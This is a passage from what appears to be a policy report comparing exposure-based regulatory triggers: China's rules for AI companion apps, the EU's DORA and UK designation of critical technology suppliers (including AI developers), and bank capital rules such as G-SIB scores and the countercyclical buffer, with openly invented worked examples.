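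The Measures are stricter with children. Providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18, and need a guardian's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the Measures for identifying vulnerable groups by a single criterion and propose adding a person's mental state. This would fit the harm better, since an isolated adult may be at greater risk than a sociable sixteen-year-old. But companies would then have to judge their customers' mental health, which is harder than checking their age.

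### The line between a companion and an assistant

The Measures exclude customer service, general question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research if they don't involve sustained emotional interaction. The draft had a looser definition, which Singer and Sheehan thought could cover nearly every public chatbot, because most sound human and will discuss feelings if asked. The final text narrowed it by adding the word "sustained" and the list of exclusions.

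It is still hard to say when an assistant becomes a companion. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar involved in drafting China's technical standards, proposed a test based on the system's behaviour. As Singer and Sheehan explain, a conversation would count as emotional interaction if it met two of three conditions: the system actively recognises the user's emotions, the result affects its answers, and it replies in a structured, empathetic style. Such a test could cover a general assistant in some conversations but not others, much as the DSA may cover only some of ChatGPT's answers.

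Because of the exclusion, the Measures don't cover several other kinds of exposure. If 50 million people could no longer do their jobs without a work assistant, its provider would still need no assessment under the Measures. The Measures also wouldn't cover the slanted assistant unless it offered companionship as well.

### An earlier trigger without a number

A slanted assistant would fit more naturally under an older Chinese trigger, which applies to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". This trigger appears in China's rules on recommendation algorithms (2022), synthetic media (2023) and generative AI (2023), according to Xie, Ren and Zhou's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026). Under the generative AI rules, a service with either feature must undergo a safety assessment and be on file or registered with the authorities. None of the three sets of rules specifies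 a number of users.

This trigger tracks potential harm more closely than a user count does. A writing tool with only 3,000 users could qualify if they were popular bloggers, while a recipe assistant with 20 million might not. However, a start-up can easily check whether it has 100,000 monthly users, but has no clear way to tell whether it is able to mobilise society. The vagueness also gives officials wide discretion. Because the same generative AI rules require content to uphold "Core Socialist Values", officials can use the trigger to control political speech as well as to reduce harm.

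The two triggers can apply together because the 2026 Measures add to the older rules rather than replace them. Chinese technology law already had a numerical threshold. Since February 2022, services with more than a million users have needed a cybersecurity review before listing their shares abroad, according to *Translation* (Creemers and Webster, 2022), an English version of the review rules.

### Small fines and large withdrawals

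The fines for breaking the Measures are small. Where no other law sets a penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). If the violation harms someone's life or health, the maximum is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000). The authorities can also suspend new registrations or order a service to close, which can hurt a provider more than a fine. App stores must check that an app has completed its assessment, and refuse or remove apps that break the rules.

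The largest companies withdrew their companion features instead of adapting them. Tencent's Yuanbao dropped its customisable AI characters on 30 June, and ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen followed on 15 July, the day the Measures took effect. Sixth Tone reports that Doubao had 382 million monthly users in June, nearly four thousand times the threshold.

The user threshold was probably not the main reason for the closures. Zhang Linghan, a law professor, told the newspaper *Southern Metropolis Daily* that platforms had too many user-made characters to check whether each had become an emotional companion, so they closed the whole feature to be safe. Another commentator quoted in the same report, *拟人化互动服务之变* (Feng, 2026), gives the threshold some weight. He argues that the big platforms exceed it so easily that they would face unlimited responsibility for reviewing what their users create.

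Officials had begun to act before July. In May, the internet regulator in a district of Hangzhou had the companion app EchoMe removed from sale after reporters found sexual suggestions and a youth mode that users could skip. Feng also cites a figure of 14,000 AI characters removed in Shanghai. In September, the CAC's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) described the second phase of a national campaign against false information, violent and vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors.

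Reported enforcement has so far focused more on the content companions produce and who receives it than on how long people use them. One reason may be that officials have no agreed measure of dependence. Zhang considers this the hardest part of the new rules because no quantitative standard defines when a service has induced addiction or when a distressed user needs human help.

The withdrawals may also have moved some of the exposure to other services. ByteDance directs former users to Maoxiang, a separate app for AI characters, and Chen paid to recreate her former boyfriend on another company's platform. Angela Zhang, a law professor quoted in ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), doubts that the rules will substantially derail companion services, because companies are working on alternatives. If a million people left one large service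 and split evenly among twelve small apps, each app would have about 83,000 users, too few to reach the monthly threshold, even though the same people might spend just as long talking to AI companions.

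## Designating the technology suppliers that banks depend on

China's threshold for companion apps counts individual users. Financial regulators in the EU and the UK can put a technology supplier under special supervision even with only a few dozen customers, if those customers are important financial firms that would struggle to replace it. Of the rules covered so far, the EU and UK rules come closest to measuring how much institutions rely on a supplier.

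The EU's version is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022). It has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, stock exchanges and other financial firms. Many of these firms rent their computing from the same few suppliers, so one supplier's failure can disrupt many of them at once, even if each firm chose its supplier carefully. DORA requires the firms to manage this risk. It also lets the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets designate a supplier as critical and supervise it directly.

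### The tests for a critical supplier

Article 31 of DORA gives the authorities four things to consider: how a supplier's failure would affect financial services, how important its customers are, whether they rely on it for critical or important functions, and how easily they could replace it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) turns these criteria into a two-step assessment. In the first step, the supplier must pass four numerical tests:

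- Share of the market: in at least one category of financial firm, such as banks or insurers, it serves at least 10% of the firms, and its customers hold at least 10% of the category's assets.
- Important banks: it serves one bank of global systemic importance, three banks of systemic importance within Europe, or one such European bank with a score above 3,000 on the scale that supervisors use to rank them.
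- Other important firms: it serves one clearing house, securities depository, trading venue or trade repository that national authorities consider systemic, or three systemic firms of other kinds, such as insurers.
- Difficulty of replacement: for at least 10% of the firms in a category, either no other supplier has the capacity to provide the service, or moving to one would be highly difficult.

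Only services that support a critical or important function count. A function is roughly critical or important if its failure would seriously damage a firm's finances or interrupt its services. Processing payments would usually qualify, but drafting staff emails would not.

In the second step, the authorities judge how badly an interruption would affect the customers, whether the important firms among them depend on each other, how essential the service is, and whether real alternatives exist. They also consider how much the supplier depends on subcontractors. If they provisionally assess a supplier as critical, it can object in writing before they decide.

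Once designated, the supplier must inform its financial customers. Its lead overseer is whichever of the three authorities is responsible for the firms that hold the largest share of assets among those customers (Springlex, *Article 31 Designation of critical ICT third-party service providers*). The overseer can demand information, inspect the supplier and recommend changes.

### An AI developer goes through the tests

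Suppose an AI developer sells a model that banks use to block fraudulent payments, and the EU has 4,000 banks with total assets of €40 trillion. The developer supplies 1,500 of these banks. Of those, 1,020 use its models only to summarise documents and write emails, while the other 480 rely on them to process payments.

| Test | Invented figures | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of banks | 480 of 4,000, or 12% | 10% | Pass |
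| Share of bank assets | €14 trillion of €40 trillion, or 35% | 10% | Pass |
| Important banks | Two of global importance | One | Pass |
| Other important firms | One systemic clearing house | One | Pass |
| No alternative supplier | 200 of 4,000, or 5% | 10% on this line or the next | Fail |
| Moving would be highly difficult | 440 of 4,000, or 11% | 10% on this line or the previous one | Pass |

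The developer passes the first step, so the authorities would go on to the second, where they would probably ask what happens to payments when the model is unavailable. The case for designation is strong if payments stop, but weak if the banks can fall back on older fraud rules for a few days with slightly higher losses.

These tests capture much more than the AI Act's count of business users does. They exclude the 1,020 banks that use the model for office work, and they give large banks extra weight through their assets. They can also pick up a supplier with very few customers, since two clearing houses in a category of 15 would make up 13% of the firms.

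The rules can miss important suppliers, though. A supplier whose only customers are the 40 largest banks, which hold 60% of bank assets, serves just 1% of banks. It would fail the first test unless it passed in another category, even though its failure could do far more damage than the fraud model's. Read literally, the rules also require a supplier to serve both important banks and other important firms, so a supplier that every bank in Europe depends on could escape designation if its customers included no systemic clearing house, exchange or insurer.

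The replacement test is hard to pass for a supplier that is only just big enough. It requires that at least 10% of all banks, or 400, would find it hard to leave the supplier. The fraud model has 480 relevant customers, so at least five in six of them must find it hard to leave. If it had 2,400, one in six would be enough.

Asking about each bank separately can also make replacement look easier than it is. Each of the 480 banks might correctly report that a rival could take it on as a customer. But if the rival has room for only 50 new banks, the other 430 would have no replacement when the first supplier failed. The authorities could notice this in the second step, but they only apply that step to suppliers that pass the first.

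According to *DORA-Art.31*, a summary by the compliance vendor The Art of Service, the suppliers that Article 31 excludes include financial firms that sell technology to other financial firms, companies that serve only their own corporate group, and suppliers whose customers are active in only one member state. Because of the last exclusion, DORA, like the Digital Services Act, can miss a service that dominates one country.

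### Registers of contracts

The figures for these tests come mainly from the supplier's customers. DORA requires each financial firm to keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers. As ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains, the three authorities collected these registers, assessed the suppliers together with national supervisors, and then heard the suppliers' objections. (ESMA is the authority for securities markets.)

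This avoids a weakness of the Digital Services Act, which relies mainly on companies' own user counts. A supplier can't understate its market share by choosing a narrow definition of "active", because hundreds of banks report their contracts independently. Regulators also learn what each service is used for, which the supplier may not know. An AI developer that sells access to a model can often see how many requests a bank sends, but not whether the bank's payments would stop if the model became unavailable.

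One weakness of the registers is that banks decide which of their own functions are critical, so two banks may classify the same use differently. If 100 of the 480 banks called fraud screening a supporting function, the developer's share would fall to 9.5% and the developer would no longer qualify, even though the banks depended on it as much as before.

Subcontracting is a bigger problem for AI, because many banks get a model through a cloud company or inside another firm's software. Suppose 300 of the 480 banks get the fraud model this way. If the authorities counted only direct contracts, the developer would have 180 banks, or 4.5%. The European Commission's rules address this in principle, since their preamble states that the authorities should assess subcontractors too. But the authorities can do this only if the registers record which model the product uses, and the bank may not know.

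Finally, a bank can use an open model without a contract by downloading it and running it on its own computers. This matters little for outages, since the developer cannot switch off the bank's copy. But if half of all banks download the same model and it has a blind spot, a register of contracts may not reveal this shared weakness.

Designating suppliers from the registers also takes time. The authorities may use data from the end of the previous year, and they published the first list in November. If banks quickly adopted a model in the spring, the authorities might therefore not consider it until the following year's assessment.

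### Nineteen suppliers, but no specialist AI developer

On 18 November 2025, the authorities published their first list of critical suppliers, which named 19 companies. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes them as large cloud providers, data centre operators, network providers and makers of technology for the financial industry. They include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

No specialist AI developer has been designated. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reported on 3 December that Anthropic and OpenAI were not on the list of designated suppliers. Officials had indicated at a conference in Paris the day before that such companies were likely to meet the criteria in future, but they gave no timetable. Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, so some AI services may already be supervised as part of a cloud company's business.

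Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in coming under the framework. Such interest is unusual for a rule that brings inspections. One possible reason is that direct supervision may help a supplier win cautious banks as customers. A search engine or social network gains no comparable advantage from designation under the Digital Services Act.

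How banks were using AI when the list came out helps explain the authorities' hesitation. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), from the body that coordinates financial authorities internationally, found that financial firms seemed to be making little use of generative AI in critical functions. It cites a 2024 survey by British regulators in which outside suppliers had implemented 33% of the AI uses that financial firms described, up from 17% two years earlier. The firms rated only about 16% of those externally supplied uses as highly important, so about 5% of all the AI uses were both highly important and supplied from outside.

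Many firms can use a supplier without depending on it for essential work. In a 2024 survey by the Swiss regulator, more than 90% of responding firms that used AI had staff using chatbots from AI companies. A trigger based on the share of firms with a contract would have covered the most popular of these suppliers immediately, while DORA's trigger would cover them only when firms started to depend on them for essential work.

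### The UK's critical third parties regime

In the UK, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the country's financial system or confidence in it. There is no 10% test. The Treasury usually acts on a recommendation from the regulators, which are the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), but it can act without one.

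The regime took effect on 1 January 2025 but covered no suppliers for the next eighteen months. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) criticised the delay. According to the news site CoinGeek, the committee urged the government to designate, by the end of the year, the AI and cloud providers that the financial sector depends on. Financial Reporter's *Financial services exposed to ‘serious harm’ from AI risks* says the committee also recommended that the Bank of England and the FCA run stress tests for an AI-driven market shock.

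At the time, the Treasury expected to be able to make its first designations within twelve months. The trade publication Mortgage Solutions (2026) named Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud as likely candidates. In a letter of 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank of England's deputy governor Breeden (2026) rejected the committee's description of the Bank's approach as "wait and see". Parliament published the official responses on 16 April. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, gave the Bank some credit but told Computer Weekly that she was "perplexed at the apparent inertia shown by the Treasury".

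The Treasury then designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, with effect from 13 July 2026. This met the committee's deadline for cloud companies. As in the EU, the list contains no specialist AI developer. The list will change as the Treasury considers further designations, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026).

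The four companies must identify and manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. The FCA says supervision focuses on the services that matter to the financial system rather than on each company's whole business. Banks remain responsible for choosing their suppliers carefully and planning for failures.

A broad test like the UK's would let the Treasury designate an AI developer whose model only 30 very large banks used, or one whose share was rising quickly but had not reached 10%. But a developer cannot work out from its own figures whether it will qualify, and a government that prefers to wait never has to explain why it did not act when a developer crossed a numerical threshold. Neither approach has been quick. The EU adopted DORA in December 2022 and published its list almost three years later. Parliament gave the British authorities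 their powers in 2023, and the first designations took effect in 2026.

### Indicators for AI in finance

DORA's tests measure dependence on technology in general, while the Financial Stability Board (FSB) has suggested indicators for AI in particular. The FSB cannot bind its members, so its indicators impose no duties, but many could supply the figures for a trigger.

| What the indicators cover | Examples | Main difficulty |
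|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Share of firms that use AI, by purpose, model and size of firm; lists of uses, graded by importance | Countries and firms define AI differently |
| Reliance on suppliers | Registers of critical AI services; number of systemically important firms that need outside AI for critical operations | Firms usually grade importance themselves |
| Concentration | Number of critical services that depend on one supplier or a group of connected suppliers; market shares | The model behind a product may be hard to identify |
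| Substitutability | Cost and time of switching; price and performance of competing models; number of competitors | Few authorities seem to examine it in depth |
| Correlated behaviour | Number of firms using each common model or set of training data; statistical links between AI use and market movements; how freely AI systems act | No direct measure exists |

Where authorities cannot get direct figures on AI adoption, the FSB suggests substitutes such as patents, job advertisements and spending on technology. The largest American banks filed more than 1,400 AI-related patent applications in ten years. A patent indicates that a bank is interested in AI, but not that the bank depends on it. These substitutes seem useful for following a trend but unsuitable for deciding who has a legal duty.

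Some of the indicators for substitutability are also indirect. Public rankings can show whether a rival language model performs as well at a similar price, but not how long a bank would need to connect it to its systems, test it and retrain staff. A bank might have five equally good alternatives and still need nine months to switch to any of them. Switching time would therefore be a better basis for a trigger, although banks would have to estimate it unless they had practised a switch.

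Concentration is difficult to measure because AI products have several layers. The FSB distinguishes chips, cloud computing, training data, models and the applications that staff use. Suppose 20 banks of equal size buy lending software from ten companies, with two banks per company. Each company has 10% of the market, but if eight of them built their software on the same model, 80% of the banks depend on that model. A regulator needs to know how many banks depend on each model to see how far an outage or a shared error could spread.

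Such a figure can move quickly. In the British survey, the three most frequently named model suppliers accounted for 44% of all those named in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. This is a count of names, so a firm that uses a model for emails may count as much as one that uses it to approve loans. Still, a rise of that size in two years suggests that a survey every few years would be a poor basis for a trigger.

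### How often authorities collect the figures

In early 2025, the Financial Stability Board asked its members how they monitored AI. It received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collected some data on adoption, most often through surveys of financial firms. Fewer than half collected data every year, and none did so more often.

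Most of the reporting exercises were voluntary, so firms with little to report, or something to hide, may not have answered. The authorities also used different definitions of AI. Some firms classified models they had bought and modified as outside products, while others classified such models as developed in-house. If one country reports that 30% of AI systems come from outside suppliers and another reports 50%, the difference may come entirely from how firms filled in the form.

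The survey found less information on what matters most for reliance. A few authorities asked how important each AI system was to the firm, and only a few asked about correlated behaviour. Respondents said that judging importance requires detailed knowledge of how a firm works, which a questionnaire may not provide.

Surveys can be frequent if their questions are simple. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau publishes figures on AI use by American businesses. It asks whether a firm uses AI to produce goods or services, and whether it expects to in the next six months. The survey is cheap and shows trends quickly, but it covers the largest financial firms unevenly and doesn't measure how much a firm depends on AI.

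A legal trigger needs more than these surveys provide. At a minimum, firms would have to respond, use the same definition and give figures for named suppliers. Otherwise, a supplier could challenge its designation by pointing to the firms that didn't respond. DORA's registers already come close to this for contracts. Adding a few entries to them would probably be easier than starting a separate collection. These entries would record which AI model each service uses, what it does and how long it would take to replace. The FSB encourages authorities to build on their existing reporting where they can.

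### A supplier that never fails

A shared AI system can also harm banks by leading many of them to the same decision, even when it works without interruption. In November 2026, the European Central Bank warned that both an outage at a common supplier and similar investment decisions could spread through the financial system, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*.

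Suppose 100 banks of equal size lend to builders. In a downturn, each bank's model has a 20% chance of advising it to stop lending. If the models are independent, about 20 banks stop, and the chance that 60 or more stop is practically zero. If 60 of the banks instead use the same model and always receive the same advice, the average number that stop is still 20, but there is a 20% chance that at least 60 stop at once. Builders could then fail for lack of credit, which would make the downturn worse.

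Each bank's model still has a 20% chance of advising it to stop, and that advice may be sensible for a single lender. A supervisor who examined the banks one at a time could approve the model at every bank and miss the danger, which comes from the number of banks that share it.

DORA might not cover the supplier of this model. With 60% of banks as customers, the supplier would easily pass the market-share test, but it would fail the replacement test if banks could switch to a rival within a week. The replacement test makes sense for outages, because banks that can switch quickly are in less danger. It gives little protection against many banks making the same decisions, because they have no reason to leave a model that seems to be working.

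Designation would not do much about the problem either. The EU authorities check whether a supplier manages its risks well enough to keep its services resilient, and the FCA states that British oversight is limited to the resilience of the services. A supplier with secure data centres, tested backups and prompt incident reports could comply fully even if its model led 60 banks to act the same way. Banks must also manage the risks of the models they use, but this duty applies to each bank's decisions separately.

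The Financial Stability Board also reports that regulators do not yet have direct indicators, such as stress-test results or measures of how AI models interact, and that there is little evidence so far of AI-driven correlations affecting markets. It suggests statistical work instead, such as comparing price movements across markets that differ in AI use. Researchers have also linked interruptions of ChatGPT to changes in trading.

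Such comparisons need care because investors often act alike for other reasons. If 60% of the funds that use a certain model sell a share on the day of a bad profit report, and 55% of the funds without it do too, most of the selling was probably a reaction to the news. Even the difference of five percentage points might exist because cautious funds prefer that model.

The number of firms that use each common model is easier to obtain and could work as a first filter. It would miss separate models that behave alike because their developers used similar training data. It could also overstate the risk, since 60 banks might use one model for different tasks or adjust it with their own data until its advice differed.

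A stress test would measure the banks' behaviour directly. Regulators could give all 100 banks the same invented downturn, ask each to run it through the system it uses for lending, and count how many would stop lending. Repeating the test with several downturns would show whether the same 60 banks responded alike each time. If they did, regulators could ask some of them to use a second model or have staff review the model's advice before acting on it. Regulators could do this as part of the AI stress tests proposed by the Treasury Committee, provided that those tests covered ordinary lending decisions as well as sudden market shocks.

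## Bank capital rules: a score for each firm and a gauge for the system

One of DORA's tests is whether a supplier serves a bank of global systemic importance. Financial authorities have used an exposure-based trigger to assign that status since 2011. Each year the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of central banks and supervisors, scores the world's largest banks by how much damage their failure would do. Banks with high scores must hold more capital, shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. A separate rule, the countercyclical capital buffer, raises the requirement for all banks that lend in a country when credit there grows unusually fast.

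### Scoring a bank

The score measures the impact of a bank's failure and deliberately ignores how likely the failure is. Under the rules in the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, a cautious bank and a reckless one with the same figures therefore get the same score. Thirteen indicators fall into five categories, each worth 20% of the total. For each indicator, the bank's score is its share of a worldwide total:

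Indicator score = (bank's amount ÷ total for all banks in the sample) × 10,000

The sample includes the 75 largest banks in the world. If an invented bank has total exposures (roughly, its loans, investments and other commitments) of €1.71 trillion, and the sample has €90 trillion, the bank's share is 1.9% and its score for size is 190. Its other figures, also invented, are:

| Category | Indicator scores | Category score |
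|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures 190 | 190 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims 280, liabilities 240 | 260 |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to other financial firms 220, borrowing from them 230, securities issued 180 | 210 |
| Substitutability | Assets held for clients 100, payments 150, underwriting 260, trading volume 260 | 170 |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives 450, assets without a market price 270, other traded securities 270 | 330 |

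Most category scores are simple averages. In the substitutability category, assets held for clients and payments count twice as much as the other two indicators, so the score is (2 × 100 + 2 × 150 + 260 + 260) ÷ 6 = 170. The bank's overall score is the average of the five categories:

(190 + 260 + 210 + 170 + 330) ÷ 5 = 232

The extra capital rises in steps, which Acadifi's *How is the G-SIB score calculated* sets out as a percentage of risk-weighted assets (assets adjusted for how risky they are):

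| Score | Extra capital |
|---|---|
| Below 130 | None |
| 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 530 or more | 3.5% |

The invented bank is just inside the 1.5% step, so if it has risk-weighted assets of €600 billion, it needs €9 billion of extra capital. In its 2013 rules, the Basel Committee presented the empty 3.5% step as an incentive for the largest banks not to grow further. If a bank reaches that step, the Committee adds a new step above it.

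Banks regularly move between steps. The FSB's *2025 List of Global Systemically Important Banks (G-SIBs)* (2025) contained 29 banks, two of which had moved up and one down. After the next assessment, Walker (2026) reported in *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief* that BNP Paribas's surcharge would rise to 2% and the Japanese bank MUFG's would fall to 1%.

The 2025 list used figures from the end of 2024, but its surcharges apply only from January 2027. This two-year delay matters less for banks than it would for a new AI service, because few banks double in size in a year.

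### What averaging the categories does

A supplier must pass all of DORA's numerical tests, whereas the bank score lets a high figure in one category make up for a low one in another. A bank with 6.5% of the sample's total exposures would reach 130 points on size alone.

Substitutability is the exception. In 2013, the Basel Committee found that this category had more influence than intended on the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting or the safekeeping of securities. It capped the category at 500 points, which adds at most 100 to the overall score. A bank therefore cannot reach the cutoff of 130 on substitutability alone, however hard its services would be to replace.

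Supervisors can use their own judgement to add such a bank, but only in exceptional cases and with evidence that others can check. A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger justification to lower its surcharge than to raise it, and the reverse applies to foreign supervisors. This makes it harder for supervisors to favour their own country's banks.

Because the scores are relative, they also limit how many banks can qualify. The scores add up to at most 10,000, so no more than 76 banks could reach 130 on the formula alone. By contrast, any number of AI models can pass a fixed training-compute threshold as the technology advances.

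However, a bank's relative score can change even if the bank does nothing. The Basel Committee converts each bank's figures into euros at the year-end exchange rate, so a rise in the dollar against the euro increases the scores of American banks. The Committee also notes that correcting one bank's data changes the score of every bank in the sample.

A more serious limitation is that a relative score does not reflect growth in the whole system. If every bank doubled its lending and derivatives, each bank's share of the total would stay the same and none would face a higher surcharge, even though a failure could do far more damage.

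### Banks that shrink in December

Ten of the thirteen indicators measure amounts outstanding on the last day of the financial year, while the other three (payments, underwriting and trading volume) count activity over the whole year. A bank can therefore lower its score by shrinking in December and growing again in January, which supervisors call window dressing.

The invented bank has a strong reason to do this. If it closes 10% of its privately traded derivatives for the last two weeks of the year, its score for that indicator falls from 450 to about 405 and its overall score from 232 to 229. Its surcharge drops from 1.5% to 1%, so it needs €3 billion less capital. Much of this incentive exists because the surcharge rises in steps. If it rose smoothly by 0.5 percentage points for every 100 points of score, closing the same derivatives would reduce the capital the bank needs by only €90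 million. In 2023, the Federal Reserve proposed smaller steps, of 0.1 percentage points, to reduce this incentive in the United States.

Banks' activity shrinks at the end of the year, but they may have reasons other than lowering their scores, such as tax, different regulations or a lull in trading. To separate these causes, Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, used detailed data on individual banks and a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group strongly affected by a policy with the change in a less affected group. For example, if derivatives fell by 8% at banks with a strong incentive to lower their scores and by 4% at the others, researchers would attribute the extra four percentage points to the scoring rules. The method works only if the two groups would have behaved alike without those rules.

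In a later summary, *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, Naylor and colleagues attribute about half of the year-end fall in privately traded derivatives to the scoring rules. That half is roughly 3% to 5% of global activity in these contracts each year. This is large for a reporting effect, but derivatives make up only one-fifteenth of a bank's score, so the figure does not show how many banks ended up in the wrong step.

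Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik examined that question for banks in the EU and found, according to a summary on the financial news site Mondo Visione, that systemically important banks shrink enough at year-end to reduce their surcharges or avoid designation. Banks with stronger capital ratios shrank less, as did those that already faced higher national surcharges. Both findings make sense if banks shrink to save capital, since a bank with plenty of capital, or one bound by a higher national requirement, has less to gain.

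Banks dispute the evidence. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, examined US data from 2018 to 2023. Its paper *GSIB scores and window dressing where is the smoking gun* concludes that the data show no clear and compelling case of systematic window dressing, and suggests that other economic forces may affect large and small banks alike. Three industry associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, also told the Basel Committee that its proposal lacked robust evidence. The Forum's members would bear the cost of a stricter rule, while Naylor and colleagues work for central banks and the institution that hosts the Basel Committee. The objection about other economic forces is less damaging to the difference-in-differences study, which tries to remove those forces and still attributes half of the fall to the rules.

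Window dressing also affects banks that don't do it. Behn, Parisi and colleagues (2018) warned in *Does the G-SIB framework incentivise window-dressing behaviour?* that it could distort the ranking in favour of the banks that do it most. Suppose banks with half of all privately traded derivatives cut their holdings by 10%. The worldwide total falls by 5%, so a bank that had 4.5% of the old total and changed nothing now has 4.7% of the new one. That adds between one and two points to its overall score, enough to move a bank at 229 into the next step.

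### From one day to the whole year

In March 2024, the Committee proposed replacing the year-end figures with averages over the year. Its consultation paper, the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2024), considered averages of daily, month-end and quarter-end values and saw advantages in daily ones. For the invented bank, the choice would work as follows:

| Method | Score if it shrinks once, in late December | Score if it shrinks on every measured date |
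|---|---|---|
| Year-end value | 229 | 229 |
| Average of four quarter-ends | 231 | 229 |
| Average of twelve month-ends | 232 | 229 |
| Average of all days | 232 | 229, but only by staying smaller all year |

Any of the averages would keep a bank from lowering its score with a single cut in December, but a determined bank could still get around a quarterly or monthly average by shrinking at the end of each period. With a daily average, it can lower its score only by actually doing less business, which is what the surcharge is meant to encourage.

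Daily figures cost more to produce, especially for assets without a market price, which banks have to value with their own models. The Committee therefore considered allowing less frequent averages for some indicators and for less important banks, but recognised that banks might then concentrate their window dressing on those indicators. Banks would still report only once a year, submitting a daily average together with month-end or quarter-end averages as a check.

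The Basel Committee (2026) published its final amendments on window dressing on 16 October 2026, along with a consultation on the scoring method. The Committee took more than two and a half years to settle the amendments, which change how banks report figures they already have.

### A gauge for the whole system

The countercyclical capital buffer deals with the growth that relative scores miss. The Basel Committee introduced it in 2010, after a financial crisis that followed years of rapid lending. It is meant to make banks build up capital during a boom so that they can absorb losses and keep lending in the bust. National authorities usually set the buffer between zero and 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. A bank that falls short can keep operating but faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

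The Committee's guide for setting the buffer is the credit-to-GDP gap:

Gap = (credit ÷ yearly GDP × 100) − long-term trend of that ratio

Credit here means all borrowing by households and non-financial companies, including from lenders other than banks. The trend comes from a Hodrick-Prescott filter, a statistical method that draws a smooth line through past data. The Committee chose a very smooth line because credit booms last much longer than ordinary business cycles. The trend at each date uses only the data available by then, since an authority cannot wait to see how a boom ends.

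If the gap is 2 percentage points or less, the guide recommends no buffer. Above that, the recommended buffer rises linearly to 2.5% at a gap of 10 points. The Committee based these two thresholds on past banking crises. It wanted the lower one to give banks two or three years' warning without raising capital requirements in normal times, and the upper one to bring in the full buffer before a major crisis.

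Suppose a country has €2.4 trillion of credit and a GDP of €1.5 trillion, so the ratio is 160%. If the trend is 154%, the gap is 6 points and the recommended buffer is:

2.5% × (6 − 2) ÷ (10 − 2) = 1.25%

If all the invented bank's loans were in this country, it would need another €7.5 billion of capital. If half were instead in a country with no buffer, its buffer rate would be 0.625% and it would need €3.75 billion. The rate depends on where the borrowers are, so foreign banks lending in the country must hold the buffer too. Lenders that aren't banks don't have to hold it, even though their loans help widen the gap.

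Supervisors don't have to show that a particular bank caused the boom, and a bank that lends cautiously still has to hold the buffer. The duty therefore falls on the firms that could suffer or spread losses, but it doesn't reward a bank for lending cautiously.

### Problems with the credit gap

One criticism is that later data can change the estimated trend considerably. *The Unreliability of Credit-to-GDP Ratio Gaps in Real Time* (Edge and Meisenzahl, 2011) compared the gaps that American authorities would have calculated at the time with those calculated from later data. The revisions were as large as the gaps, mainly because the end of a trend line is hard to estimate. An authority might therefore order banks to raise capital in response to a boom that no longer appears in the revised data.

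Repullo and Saurina (2011), in *The Countercyclical Capital Buffer of Basel III*, objected that the gap tends to move in the opposite direction to economic growth. If GDP in the example fell by 5% and credit stayed at €2.4 trillion, the ratio would rise from 160% to 168%. Before the trend adjusted, the gap would be about 14 points, which under the guide calls for the full 2.5% buffer during a recession, when banks need to be able to use their capital.

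The gap can also fail to signal fast credit growth for years after a long boom. Suppose the ratio reaches 200%, falls to 150% in a bust, and then climbs quickly to 170%. The trend may still be near 180% because of the earlier boom, so the gap is negative and the recommended buffer under the guide is zero, even though credit is growing fast again.

Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014), economists at the Bank for International Settlements, defended the measure in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*. They pointed out that it is meant to protect banks from the losses that follow credit booms, not to smooth the business cycle. They also found that it had been the best single early-warning indicator of banking crises across many countries, even using only the data available at the time. That finding is a good answer to the criticism about revisions, since an alarm can be useful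 even if the estimate behind it later changes. Their defense is weaker on when to release the buffer, because quarterly figures on credit and GDP arrive too late in a crisis.

### Room for judgement

Authorities must consider the guide and explain their decisions, but the Committee never intended them to follow it mechanically. They can also use house prices, lending terms or signs of stress in markets. They normally give banks up to a year to meet an increase, but a cut takes effect immediately.

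British and American authorities used this freedom differently. The Bank of England introduced a 1% buffer in November 2018, although the UK's credit gap was well below zero, and cut it to zero in March 2020 as the pandemic began. The Federal Reserve kept its buffer at zero throughout. Under the guide, the buffer would have been zero in both countries, so the UK had one to release only because its authorities had departed from the guide.

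The pandemic was also a shock that did not come from a credit boom. Several authorities have since adopted a positive buffer for normal times, which they can release in response to any kind of shock. The Basel Committee supported the option in 2022. This makes the policy less dependent on a single indicator, but also less like a trigger that banks can predict.

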